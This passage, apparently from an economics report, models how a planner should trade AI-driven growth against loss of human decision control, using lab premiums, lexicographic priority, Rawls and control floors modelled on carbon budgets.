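In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded chips in groups of three with help from an AI. About 44 percent preferred an AI that suggested moves and 19 percent preferred one that made the moves for them, though only the second kind significantly raised the group's total gains. Participants may have given up gains to keep control, or they may have thought they could improve on the AI's suggestions. When one player let the AI act, players who weren't using it gained 21.6 percent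 more. Someone deciding whether to keep control has little reason to count this gain to others, but a planner would include it in consumption.

### From a laboratory premium to φ

Suppose the 16.7 percent premium applied to control as a whole. A person would then need 16.7 percent more consumption to accept losing all of it, so φ would be $\log 1.167$, or about 0.15. (Reading the premium as a 16.7 percent cut in consumption instead gives 0.18, and the linear planner would then use AI for 40.4 years with the value of life held at six, or 38.4 years with control added on top.) The next table applies three measured premiums to the worked example. In the nonlinear forms, φ sets the value of the first small loss of control. These calculations are illustrations, and none of the experimenters proposed using their results this way.

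| Source of φ | φ | Linear, life held at six | Linear, on top of six | Logarithm, added | Scales the value of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No value on control | 0 | 40 years | 40 years | 40 years | 40 years |
| Freundt and colleagues | 0.05 | 40.1 | 39.6 | 38.5 | 36.0 |
| Bartling and colleagues | 0.15 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 35.1 | 28.9 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, highest | 0.25 | 40.5 | 37.7 | 31.4 | 22.8 |

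In the linear forms, a weight of this size barely changes the planner's choice, but in the last column, the Zurich premium removes 11 years. When γ = 2, a φ of 0.15 cuts AI use from 4.5 years to between 3.5 and 3.7 in all four forms. So even if the laboratory figure were exactly right, its effect would depend on assumptions that laboratory experiments can't test.

### Is one choice like all of them?

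Freundt and colleagues point out that if autonomy works like an ordinary good, their method measures the value of one additional choice. A participant who gives up a choice between two lotteries still decides where to live, whom to marry and how to vote. How much they value the choice they gave up may reveal little about how much they would value their last remaining one.

The linear and logarithmic forms give similar results for small losses of control but can differ widely for large ones. With φ = 0.15, a fall in control to 1 percent is as bad as a 14 percent cut in consumption in the linear form and a 50 percent cut in the logarithmic form.

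The small stakes are also a problem. Participants in Zurich earned about 80 dollars on average, and the evidence that the premium grows with the stakes comes from doubling them once. Bartling and colleagues cite studies of larger decisions, in which entrepreneurs and scientists choose careers with lower earnings, apparently for more independence. However, Freundt and colleagues warn that such pay gaps could reflect measurement error or a factor the researchers left out.

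The laboratory loss is also brief and private. A principal gives up one project for one round, while $h$ in the growth model falls for everybody and, under simple erosion, never recovers. Buffat and colleagues found no average difference between individuals and teams, which gives mild support for applying the premium to groups. But in an earlier write-up with the same main title, *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, teams that reached decisions smoothly placed a much lower value on control than individuals did, often close to zero. Since the value can change even between one person and a small team, it may not carry over to a country, which is not much like either.

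### Whose decision is it?

A deeper problem is that these experiments measure what people pay to decide *for themselves*, while φ is meant to measure the value of having people, rather than AI, make society's decisions. For any one person, someone else already makes most of those decisions. A nurse, for example, loses no decision of her own if an AI replaces the central bankers who set interest rates. If people pay the premium for self-reliance, as Ferreira and colleagues found, it has little to do with her case.

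A better guide would be how much more people mind handing a decision to a machine than to a person, but existing results conflict even on the direction of the difference. Freundt and colleagues found that people would pay only half as much to keep a choice from a coin toss as from a stranger. Participants in Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's experiments also preferred the AI to the person. In Japan, though, students valued control about twice as much when the agent was a program as when it was human (41 points against 19), while in France there was little difference. Taken literally, some of these results would make φ negative for decisions that other people now make, but it would be reckless to conclude this from coin tosses and random programs. None of these games include anything like an election, whereas the nurse can vote against the government that appoints the central bankers.

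A related mistake is to confuse deciding with doing. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people would hand to AI agents, found that people value taking part in some activities for more than the result. That could be a good reason to keep cooking dinner oneself, but people could still do so in a society where AI makes every consequential decision, so this value shouldn't count toward φ.

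### Maybe people just don't mind very much

One could accept the small numbers. People in these experiments had real money at stake and could have paid much more for control, but most didn't. More than a quarter of Freundt and colleagues' participants would pay to avoid choosing. Dykstra, Exley and Niederle (2022) found in *When Do Individuals Give Up Agency?* that people give up their choice more readily when they are less sure what they would choose, apparently because this spares them the decision. According to *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary from the Swiss research institute TWI, most people in a lottery experiment were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximized expected value. On this view, φ is probably near 0.1, and anyone who prefers 0.5 would need to point to behavior that shows such a strong attachment.

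This argument makes a large φ hard to defend as a measure of what people currently pay to make everyday decisions themselves. It is weaker as an argument about permanent disempowerment, because nobody in these studies was offered that choice. Someone who lets an algorithm pick a lottery can still make the next decision themselves, and their willingness to delegate may depend on knowing that.

No one can ask the people who would live with most of the consequences how much they value control. If the planner discounts the future at 1 percent a year, 45 percent of the total discounted weight falls on years more than 80 years away, when almost everyone alive will be someone who hasn't been born yet. They may not share today's preferences, especially if they grow up with little control. A modeler can still choose φ for them on ethical grounds, but should present it as a value judgment, not as a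 preference revealed by people's choices.

### Keep instrumental value out of φ

Control also protects people from disaster, for instance by letting them switch off a failing system. That benefit belongs in the equations for growth and risk, not in the weight φ.

Suppose the planner places no intrinsic value on control at all, but each year of AI use becomes more dangerous as control falls:

$$\delta(h)=0.01+0.01(1-h).$$

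The yearly extinction risk is then 1 percent when people control everything and approaches 2 percent as they lose control. With logarithmic utility and the other inputs unchanged, the planner stops using AI after about 11 years instead of 40. The doubling of risk is an assumption, but it shortens AI use more than any of the laboratory premiums did.

A modeler could get the same 11 years by leaving the risk at 1 percent and setting φ to about 0.65 in the logarithmic form. But the two models would produce different results if engineers found a way to keep AI equally safe no matter how little people control. The planner who valued control only for safety would go back to 40 years, while the one with the inflated φ would still stop at 11.

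A survey that asks how much people would pay to keep humans in charge of AI can't measure φ directly, because many respondents will be thinking about accidents and lost jobs. The question would have to specify that incomes and safety would be the same with AI in charge, and respondents would have to believe it.

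## What happens when control ranks above consumption?

A planner who adds control to utility will give some of it up if the gain in consumption is large enough. Under lexicographic priority, the planner never does. The name comes from dictionaries, which use the second letter of a word only to order words that share the first. In the same way, this planner compares plans by the human decision share $h$, and considers Jones's expected welfare $W$, which covers consumption and survival, only if two plans tie:

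$$A \succ B \quad\text{if}\quad h_A > h_B,\ \text{ or }\ h_A = h_B \text{ and } W_A > W_B.$$

In the worked example, AI erodes control from the first day, so the planner uses no AI. The growth rate, the curvature of utility and the extinction risk don't change this choice. One day of full AI use would reduce human control by about 0.014 percentage points, and the planner would refuse it even if it doubled consumption forever. This result and the other calculations here are illustrations that use Jones's inputs and the assumed erosion rate of 5 percent.

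### Why a very large weight isn't enough

A large control weight φ can produce the same choice in a particular case. In the additive model with two logarithmic terms, the planner deploys no AI if φ is at least 0.8 and AI raises growth to 10 percent. At 30 percent growth, φ has to be at least 4.8, and for every finite φ, the planner starts using AI if it raises growth enough.

No other utility function can represent the ranking either, if $h$ and consumption vary continuously. Suppose a function assigned a number to each combination of $h$ and $c$. At every level of $h$, a consumption of 2 would need a higher number than a consumption of 1, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different levels of $h$ can't overlap, because a society with more control must score higher than one with less, even if it is poorer. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of $h$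 would need a different fraction. That is impossible, because the fractions can be put in a numbered list, while the levels of $h$ between 0 and 1 are too numerous for any list.

The proof fails if $h$ can take only a hundred values, because a modeler could then compress every possible level of welfare into the gap between one value of $h$ and the next. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) uses this kind of compression in an AI system, where the higher goal is simply whether an action is permitted.

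The same conclusion holds when outcomes are uncertain. Standard expected utility theory assumes continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes Melvin Hausner's 1954 proof that expected utility still applies without this assumption, but each outcome has a list of utilities, and the decision maker compares the lists entry by entry.

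### When the ranking calls for more AI

A planner who puts control first isn't always against AI. Suppose people effectively control only 80 percent of consequential decisions today, partly because they lack information, and AI helps at first:

$$h(T)=0.8+0.02\,T-0.001\,T^2.$$

Control peaks at 90 percent after ten years of AI use, then falls to 80 percent after twenty years and to zero after forty. The planner stops using AI at ten years, whatever the growth rate. With γ = 2, Jones's planner would have stopped after 4.5 years, so putting control first more than doubles the time AI is used.

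The extra years add to the extinction risk. Since survival counts only in $W$, the planner would accept almost any risk of extinction to give the survivors slightly more control. A modeler can avoid this flaw in the ranking by treating extinction as a total loss of control and ranking plans by expected control, $e^{-\delta T}h$. In this example, the planner then stops after 5.6 years.

Control could also erode without AI, for instance in a country that declines to use it while its rivals push ahead with it. Suppose control would fall by 7 percent a year without AI and by 5 percent with it. Even after adding the 1 percent extinction risk, AI preserves more expected control, so the planner runs it at full intensity for as long as these rates hold, and would do so even if AI produced no growth. But if control fell by only 5.9 percent a year without AI, the planner would use none. Without good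 estimates of these rates, nobody could say which case applied to a real society.

### Rawls and the priority of liberty

The best-known ranking of this kind is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls's first principle protects basic liberties, such as the right to vote and freedom of speech and conscience, and his second concerns opportunities and wealth. Society must satisfy the first before it turns to the second, so it may restrict liberty only for the sake of liberty. *A Critique of Rawls's Arguments for the Lexical Priority of Liberties* (Davenport, 1996) quotes Rawls as writing that earlier principles have "an absolute weight, so to speak, with respect to later ones".

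The priority applies only once a society is developed enough for people to exercise their liberties. *The Priority of Liberty* (Taylor, 2014) distinguishes three readings of this condition. A society might need enough wealth to run courts and police, enough to give people the schooling, media and leisure to form a plan for their lives, or enough to help them carry out that plan. Taylor defends the second reading.

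The United States, whose consumption Jones uses, passed that threshold long ago, so its planner would still use no AI. A poorer society might first need to double its consumption. At 10 percent growth, that takes about seven years of AI and leaves people in control of 71 percent of decisions. Rawls allows such sacrifices only "so that in due course everyone can enjoy these freedoms". Under simple erosion, people never regain the other 29 percent, so his exception would apply only if control could recover.

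Rawls argued that people who have reached a certain level of wealth won't exchange liberty for economic gains, because further gains matter less to them. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, replies that this is an empirical judgment. He adds that if every individual did rank liberty first, a utilitarian who summed people's utilities would rank it first too, so a planner would need no separate principle to give it priority. The experiments on decision rights provide little evidence that people have such preferences, although they didn't cover giving up control permanently.

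### What would justify such a strict ranking?

Taylor argues that Rawls often commits an "inference fallacy" by showing that liberty serves something very important and then concluding that liberty must have absolute priority. For example, equal liberties support self-respect, but a small restriction that applied equally to everyone, such as a ban on Holocaust denial, would probably leave self-respect intact. The importance of self-respect therefore justifies giving liberty high priority, but not absolute priority.

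According to Taylor, a successful argument must identify an interest that outranks all others and show that liberty is indispensable to it. Taylor finds such an interest in Rawls's idea that free people care most about being able to form and revise their own aims. Free speech is indispensable to this because people can't properly reconsider a view they aren't allowed to discuss. The case for protection from arbitrary arrest is less clear above a basic minimum, since more public support for the media might make up for a slightly higher risk of arrest.

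This argument is hard to extend to the whole of $h$, since people can still revise their aims while AI schedules hospital shifts. It is hard to apply even to political decisions. Taylor imagines a country that gives the vote to a random tenth of its citizens at each election. This might protect speech and conscience just as well as universal suffrage, and it would save everyone else time. An AI government that respected civil liberties would raise the same difficulty. Taylor's tentative answer is that people need to take part in making laws to develop and exercise their sense of justice. If that is right, even an excellent AI ruler couldn't replace self-government, but the argument supports priority for human control over lawmaking and similar decisions, not for every percentage point of $h$.

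### Do ordinary preferences come close?

In *Rawls's Lexical Orderings are Good Economics*, Cooter (1989) defends Rawls against the charge of bad economics. Economists rarely see lexical preferences in markets, where people trade one good for another. Cooter replies that standard economic preferences "closely resemble lexical orderings" in the range of choices Rawls had in mind, at least for the priority of liberty.

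We can test this with the additive model. The table shows the permanent increase in consumption that would compensate people for losing one percentage point of control, assuming a linear control term and φ = 0.5.

| Consumption (today = 1) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 11% | No raise is enough |
| 100 | 0.5% | 100% | No raise is enough |

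Cooter's claim holds for very rich people if γ is above 1. Their utility from consumption is so close to its ceiling that no increase in consumption can make up for a substantial loss of control. At γ = 2 and four times today's consumption, no amount of money would compensate people for losing more than half of their control. Under logarithmic utility, enough money would always compensate them.

But Jones's planner decides at today's level of consumption, where half a percent is enough at any curvature. At 2 percent growth without AI, consumption would take about 70 years to quadruple. The surveys of environmental goods also cast doubt on the pattern, because willingness to pay rose more slowly than income.

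The resemblance also disappears when the loss is uncertain. At γ = 2 and a hundred times today's consumption, no increase in consumption could compensate people for a certain loss of ten percentage points, but they would accept a one-in-ten chance of that loss if their consumption doubled. A lexical planner would refuse both trades. Taylor (2003) notes in *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty* that Rawls later rejected this line of defense, the argument about diminishing economic advantages, because it conflicted with his argument about free people's highest interest.

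### A little slack

In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, the computer scientists Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) also soften the ranking. They study Markov decision processes, which model a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. They consider a strict order too rigid because it rules out accepting a minimal risk in return for a large cost saving. Their algorithm first finds the best achievable value of the top goal. It then keeps every action that comes within a set margin, called slack, of that value and picks the one that does best on the second goal.

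The order of the goals can also depend on the situation. In their example of a partly self-driving car, when the driver is tired, the route must favor roads where the car can drive itself, with no slack. When the driver is alert, travel time comes first, with some slack to allow more automated driving. Rawls's wealth condition works the same way, with a society's level of development in place of the driver's tiredness.

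With 5 percent slack, the planner in the worked example may let $h$ fall to 0.95. This permits

$$T=\frac{-\ln 0.95}{0.05}\approx 1.03 \text{ years}$$

of AI use, which raises consumption by 11 percent. The planner uses the whole allowance with γ at 1, 2 or 3, because it would want more than a year of AI in each case. Faster growth wouldn't extend the year. If extinction counts as a loss of control, the allowance shrinks to about ten months.

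Slack makes a much bigger difference near a peak. In the example where control first rises, 5 percent slack permits between 3.3 and 16.7 years of AI. The planner with γ = 2 can then return to its preferred 4.5 years, while the one with logarithmic utility chooses the full 16.7.

Slack also makes the planner's choice depend on which other options are available. Suppose the options are no AI, ten months of AI and twenty months, which leave people with 100, 96 and 92 percent of decisions. The planner picks ten months, because twenty months falls outside the 5 percent allowance. If the no-AI option is removed, the best available level of control is 96 percent, so twenty months falls within the allowance and the planner picks it.

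This matters because past choices remove options. Suppose a planner reviews the policy every year and measures slack from the control that remains. Each time, the planner finds that one more year loses 4.9 percent of that control, which is just within the limit. Under logarithmic utility, the planner continues for 40 years, the same as if control had no value. Wray and colleagues prevent these losses from accumulating by limiting slack at each step. If each step counts for $d$ times as much as the one before, losses of $\eta$ at every step add up to at most $\eta/(1-d)$, so they set $\eta$ to $(1-d)$ times the total slack. Because of the discounting, however, losses in the distant future use up very little of the total. A modeler who cares about those losses could always measure slack from today's level of control, which turns the limit into a fixed floor on control.

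### Training AI systems to rank goals

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues developed algorithms that learn ranked goals by trial and error in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The designer doesn't need to know in advance how much safety is achievable. They prove that their methods converge to the correct ranking under certain conditions, but don't guarantee safety during learning. For one family of algorithms, the proof requires the system to try every action in every situation infinitely often. A society can't use such trials to learn which uses of AI permanently destroy its control. *LexiSafe* (2026) applies a safety-first ranking to learning from recorded data, which avoids dangerous experiments but requires data on the relevant dangers.

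Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses the ranking to make an AI system corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or shut it down. The system has five goals, in descending order of priority: deferring to people, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Nayebi combines them in a weighted sum, with gaps between the weights large enough that the task can't outweigh the safety goals. Finite weights work because the task reward has an upper limit and deference is all or nothing, with the system scoring 1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it.

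Human control in a growth model can change in much smaller steps. At γ = 2, even infinite consumption would add only one unit to today's utility of six, so with a linear weight φ above 100, the planner would not give up a full percentage point of control for any amount of consumption. It could still give up smaller fractions. If the value of life stays at six, this planner would also consider a rich society that had lost control of a tenth of its decisions worse than an extinct one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) avoids finite weights by giving a shutdown instruction infinitely more importance than the task.

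Nayebi also models gradual loss of control on a scale from 0 to 1, and forbids any action expected to cause more loss than doing nothing. Under simple erosion, that rule would prohibit all AI use. The paper's guarantee over many rounds is much weaker than the one for a single round. The conditions for the many-round guarantee can hold only if each round counts for less than a ninth as much as the one before, and the bound on the chance of failure then grows more than ninefold with every added round. That guarantee is therefore a poor guide to keeping control over decades.

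### Tiny probabilities

The most serious problem with lexicographic priority is how it treats risk. Shakerinava and colleagues formalize a "Safety First" rule, under which any chance of an infinitely bad outcome, however small, makes a plan worse than every safe plan. If permanent disempowerment is that outcome, an extra one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs any gain in consumption. Nobody can estimate such risks to nine decimal places, so errors in the estimates would often decide which plan is chosen. Consumption would matter only when plans tied exactly on risk, which would almost never happen. The planner would also keep cutting consumption to fund safeguards as long as each cut reduced the risk by any amount.

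In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that theories with such priorities face three problems. If the priority applies only to losses that are certain to happen, it becomes irrelevant, because losses of control are rarely certain. If it applies to every possible loss, it becomes absurdly demanding. A probability cutoff between the two creates a paradox. Suppose the planner ignores risks below 1 percent. Two AI projects with independent 0.8 percent risks of disempowerment are each acceptable alone, but together they carry a risk of about 1.6 percent and are not. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) disputes the broader conclusion and argues that lexical theories can give satisfactory guidance under risk.

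One proposed repair, from *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023), is for an AI system to calculate how badly an action is expected to violate its duties, round the result, and let other benefits decide between actions that round to the same number. Unlike a rule that ignores small probabilities, this distinguishes a small risk of killing one person from the same risk of killing a billion. To stop an agent from splitting one large risk into many small ones, Barrington proposes finer rounding for agents that have already taken risks. A growth model would then need to track past risk as another state variable.

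Rounding works less well for $h$, because even losing all control counts as a loss of only 100 percentage points. If the planner rounds to the nearest point, a 1-in-250 chance of total disempowerment is an expected loss of 0.4 points, which rounds to zero, so the planner would accept it for a trivial gain in consumption. Barrington solves this by counting the harm a second time among the ordinary benefits and costs, which for human control means bringing back φ, so that the harm still matters when the rounded numbers tie.

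Slack has the same weakness, since losing control within the allowance doesn't count against a policy. It also requires a cardinal measure of control, because with $h^2$ in place of $h$, the same 5 percent slack would permit only half as much AI. The size of the slack needs a justification too. Matching it to the measurement error would keep policy from depending on meaningless differences, but then worse measurement would permit more AI. An error of 5 percent would allow about one year of use, and 20 percent about four and a half.

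## What happens when a minimum of control is required?

A control floor is a minimum value of the human decision share $h$ that every permitted plan must meet. The planner picks the permitted plan with the highest expected welfare, which in Jones's model depends only on consumption and survival. This planner places no value on control above the floor, but cannot go below the floor for any gain in consumption.

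Under simple erosion, $h=e^{-\kappa T}$, so a floor of $h_{\min}$ limits total AI use to

$$T\le\frac{\ln(1/h_{\min})}{\kappa}.$$

With a floor of 50 percent and an erosion rate of 5 percent, the cap is 13.9 years. By then consumption has risen fourfold and the total extinction risk is 13 percent. These illustrative calculations again combine Jones's inputs with an assumed erosion rate. The planner with logarithmic utility, who would choose 40 years of AI without the floor, stops at the cap. At γ = 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years because of the extinction risk. People still make 80 percent of decisions at that point, so the floor doesn't affect the planner's choice.

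The table shows how the level of the floor affects the planner with logarithmic utility.

| Control floor | Years of AI use | Consumption (today = 1) | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2% |
| 75% | 5.8 | 1.8 | 6% |
| 50% | 13.9 | 4 | 13% |
| 25% | 27.7 | 16 | 24% |
| 13.5% or lower | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |

The cap depends only on the floor and the erosion rate, so faster growth doesn't change it, though it makes people richer by the time they reach it. Doubling the erosion rate κ halves the cap to 6.9 years. At the rates of skill loss that Park and colleagues calculated, the cap would be about 35 years for pilots (2 percent) and 6 years for GPS users (12 percent). In the additive model with two logarithmic terms and φ = 0.5, any erosion rate of 8 percent or more ruled out AI completely. A floor below 100 percent never rules it out by itself, because control takes time to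 fall.

Making AI less deadly makes a control floor more important, even if κ doesn't change, because the planner's fear of extinction no longer limits AI use as tightly. Suppose engineers cut the extinction risk from 1 percent per year of AI use to 0.1 percent. The planner with γ = 2 would then want 26.7 years of AI instead of 4.5, which would leave people with 26 percent of decisions. The floor that had no effect at the higher risk would now cut AI use almost in half.

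A floor also doesn't protect the control above it. If AI raised growth to only 6.5 percent a year, the planner with logarithmic utility would use it for 7.7 years. After accounting for the extinction risk, the benefit would be worth about 2 percent of consumption. People would lose control of 32 percent of decisions, leaving $h$ at 68 percent, which a 50 percent floor permits. Anyone who thinks this is a bad trade needs a positive control weight as well as a floor.

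### A budget or a speed limit

If people can't regain control, the floor limits total AI use to the equivalent of 13.9 years at full intensity. Society can use that up in 13.9 years or spread it over 139 years at a tenth of full intensity. Either way, people end up with half of today's control, and any further AI use would breach the floor.

Recovery turns the budget into a speed limit. When people regain a proportion $r$ of their lost control each year, control can stay at the floor for as long as the yearly losses are no larger than the gains. This requires

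$$a\le\frac{r(1-h_{\min})}{\kappa h_{\min}}.$$

With recovery of 2 percent a year and a minimum control level of 50 percent, society could run AI at up to 40 percent of full intensity forever.

A planner in a hurry would run AI at full intensity at first, reach the minimum level of control after 17 years and then cut the intensity to 0.4. Growth from AI would fall from 10 to 4 percent a year and the extinction risk from 1 to 0.4 percent. The planner with logarithmic utility would still reach the equivalent of 40 years of full use, but it would take 74 calendar years. This delay does not reduce welfare in Jones's static model, because only the total amount of AI use matters there. A model with calendar time would count the delayed growth as a loss.

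The limit also depends on how people regain control. If they need some control to regain more, so that the recovery term is $rh(1-h)$, the limit becomes $r(1-h_{\min})/\kappa$.

| Control floor | No recovery: total years of full use | Recovery: highest lasting intensity | Recovery that requires control: highest lasting intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 5.8 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
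| 50% | 13.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 27.7 | No limit | 0.3 |

At a floor of 90 percent, the two kinds of recovery permit nearly the same intensity of AI use. At 25 percent, one permits full use forever, while the other permits less than a third of that. A modeler who chooses a low floor therefore needs to know how well people recover control after losing most of it, and no society has tested that with AI.

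### What does the floor cost?

The shadow price of a constraint is the welfare gained by loosening it by one unit. For the planner with logarithmic utility at the 50 percent floor, another year of AI would add 0.1 to utility through growth and subtract 0.074 through extinction risk. The net gain of 0.026 is worth about 2.6 percent of consumption. Lowering the floor by one percentage point would allow 0.4 more years of AI, so the shadow price is about 1 percent of consumption per percentage point of control.

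At γ = 2 the shadow price is zero because the planner would keep control above the floor even without the requirement. Requiring this much control therefore leaves the planner no worse off, but that doesn't imply that control is worthless.

In the model with two logarithmic terms, an additive planner with a control weight φ of about 0.61 would stop at the same point as a planner with a 50 percent floor on control.

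| Control floor | Value of one more year of AI (share of consumption) | Shadow price of one point of control (share of consumption) | φ that gives the same answer (logarithmic form) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 0.77 |
| 75% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.73 |
| 50% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.61 |
| 25% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.34 |

A stricter minimum forces the planner to stop AI sooner, which makes the next year of AI more valuable. But the gain from lowering the minimum by one percentage point doesn't rise steadily as the minimum gets stricter, because each point allows less extra time when control is high. Giving up one point allows only about 0.2 more years of AI when people control nearly everything, compared with 0.8 when they control 25 percent.

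Readers can use the last column to check whether a floor matches their beliefs about the value of control. The laboratory premiums for keeping decision rights gave weights between 0.05 and 0.25, which correspond to floors of only 15 to 21 percent in the logarithmic form. So someone who defends a 50 percent floor must either value control far more than those experiments imply or have a reason for the floor that φ doesn't measure, such as a belief that self-government is a right.

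This translation can fail. In the linear form with the value of life held at six, the stopping condition holds at 13.9 years when φ is about 1.31. But expected welfare there is 5.86, compared with 6.00 without any AI and 5.95 after about 45 years. The floor would stop society near the low point between the two welfare peaks. Someone with these preferences would rank no AI first, unrestricted AI second and the floor last. No other linear weight reproduces the floor's stopping time either, and the same is true if the value of control is added to the six.

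### How climate economists use ceilings

Climate economists have a similar choice. They can put a price on the harm from each ton of carbon, known as the social cost of carbon, and weigh it against the cost of cutting emissions. Or they can set a ceiling on carbon in the atmosphere and find the cheapest way to stay below it.

In *A Hotelling Model with a Ceiling on the Stock of Pollution*, Chakravorty, Magné and Moreaux (2006) study a planner who chooses between cheap coal and more expensive solar power. Carbon from the coal builds up in the atmosphere, and a fixed proportion of it leaves each year. A ceiling on this stock is equivalent to assuming that carbon does almost no damage below some level and enormous damage above it. They justify the ceiling partly on the grounds that the true damage at each level is hard to estimate, and the same could be said of the function $w(h)$ that turns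 control into utility.

At first their planner burns coal freely and the stock of carbon rises. The shadow price of carbon rises at the discount rate plus the rate at which the atmosphere removes carbon. Once the stock reaches the ceiling, emissions can't exceed what the atmosphere removes, so coal use without cleanup has to stay constant. Recovery produces the same kind of speed limit for AI. Later, coal becomes so scarce that the planner wants to burn less than the limit allows, and the shadow price of carbon falls to zero.

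The removal rate enters the price because carbon emitted early has partly disappeared by the time the ceiling starts to matter. *The safe carbon budget* (van der Ploeg, 2018) instead limits cumulative emissions, so early and late emissions use up the budget equally, and the cost of staying within it rises only at the interest rate. Human control follows the same pattern before it reaches the floor. Without recovery, the cost of using up another year of AI rises at the discount rate ρ. With recovery, it rises at $\rho+r/h$, because early losses matter less when people have time to reverse part of them. If ρ is 1 percent and $r$ is 2 percent, the cost rises 3 percent a year when people control everything ($h=1$) and 5 percent a year just before they reach the 50 percent floor.

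Models don't always follow such rules. Gollier notes in *The cost-efficiency carbon pricing puzzle* that without uncertainty, the carbon price under a fixed budget should grow at the interest rate, but in many models it grows by more than 7 percent a year. Gollier explores whether uncertainty about green technology could explain the gap.

In the coal model, Chakravorty and colleagues find that if cleaning up carbon has a constant cost per unit, the planner never does it before the stock reaches the ceiling, however cheap it is. By analogy, a planner required to keep a minimum of human control might put off training people or protecting human review until control had fallen to that minimum. Waiting would be efficient if those measures took effect immediately. But if training takes ten years, control would fall below the minimum before the first graduates arrived. A realistic model would have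 to include that delay or require the measures to start early.

A modeler can also combine a price on harm with a limit. The carbon price in van der Ploeg's model has two parts, one for the economic damage from each ton and one for the cost of staying within the budget. Suppose the additive planner has a logarithmic control term with φ = 0.15, the weight derived from the Zurich experiment, and also faces the 50 percent floor. The planner still stops at 13.9 years. The price of one point of control is still about 1.05 percent of consumption, but 0.26 percentage points now come from the direct value of control and 0.79 from the floor. The floor's part shrinks as φ rises and reaches zero at φ = 0.61. Unlike a model with only a floor, the combined model also values control above the floor.

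### Is the level of the floor arbitrary?

Requiring a minimum of control avoids having to assign a value to control, but someone still has to choose the minimum, and the only reason to choose 50 percent is that it is a round number.

Some economists think that choosing a target is still easier than estimating a value. *Bringing the economics of biodiversity into policy and decision-making* (Groom, Lowe and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments price wildlife by the cost of meeting an agreed target. Analysts would list the ways to restore biodiversity from cheapest to most expensive, and the cost of the last measure needed to reach the target would become the price. Government departments could use this price to judge projects such as roads or housing. When surveyed about what they would pay for wildlife, people often give nearly the same answer for small and large improvements, whereas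 the costs of land and restoration are observable. The UK Treasury is considering the method for its official guidance on public spending.

A government could price human control in the same way, by estimating how much output it loses when people rather than AI make certain decisions. A hospital, for example, can measure what it costs to have doctors review AI diagnoses much more easily than it can measure what human control of medicine is worth to society.

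Stern, Stiglitz and colleagues (2022), in *A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate Goal*, defend targets for a different reason. They point out that 3.5 to 4 degrees of warming is optimal in standard climate models, largely because those models handle extreme risks badly. As a first step, they suggest adding a limit on greenhouse gases to the models' optimization. Adding a control floor to Jones's model likewise leaves the measure of welfare unchanged and rules out results that people have other reasons to reject.

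In *Keep climate policy focused on the social cost of carbon*, Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021) argue that setting a carbon price to meet a climate target replaces scientific estimates of damage with political choices. A government without a climate target, such as the first Trump administration, would have a target-based carbon price of zero. The prices are also very uncertain. Estimates of the price needed to limit warming to 1.5 degrees range from 135 to 5,500 dollars a ton, partly because they depend on technologies that companies don't yet sell.

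The shadow price of control has the same problem. With the 50 percent floor and logarithmic utility, it is zero if AI raises growth to 5.4 percent, because the planner uses no AI. It is 2.9 percent of consumption per point at 15.4 percent growth, and 7.9 percent at 30 percent. The cap on AI use is 13.9 years in every case. A government would therefore need to know κ to enforce the cap directly, and would also need to know the growth rate to judge individual projects by the shadow price.

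A target can also lead modelers to make convenient assumptions. Aldy and colleagues describe how British analysts substantially lowered their carbon price by assuming that Britain would buy emission cuts from abroad after 2030. A modeler could weaken a control floor as easily by assuming that people will recover control later. If $r$ rises from zero to 2 percent, the permanent limit of 13.9 years disappears and people can use AI forever at 40 percent intensity. Models should therefore count recovery only if institutions have shown that they can take decisions back from AI.

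A point of no return would give a better reason for choosing a particular minimum level of control. According to MIT's summary, the model of shared knowledge by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar has a critical threshold in a society's stock of general knowledge, and a community's future depends on whether the stock is above or below it. If researchers found a similar threshold for control, they could set the minimum somewhat above it. Choosing the margin would still require a judgment about risk, but a much narrower one than choosing any number between 0 and 1.

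The arbitrariness objection is weaker than it appears, because φ is also uncertain and the choice of $w(h)$ can change the additive planner's answer by decades. A floor at least makes the judgment easy to see, since a legislature can debate whether people should keep at least half of today's decisions, while few legislators could say whether φ should be 0.4 or 0.6.

### One floor or several?

A single floor on $h$ may not protect the decisions that people care about most. If military decisions make up 5 percent of the total, a 90 percent floor would still let AI make all of them.

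Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider separate participation thresholds for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Each threshold would set a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, the groups that can force a decision. The minimum would depend on what makes decisions in that area legitimate and how easily people could reverse them. They suggest that standards bodies could treat the makeup of these coalitions as a dimension of AI risk, alongside reliability and security. They also recommend regularly testing whether an organization could restore human decision making, which would provide evidence about $r$.

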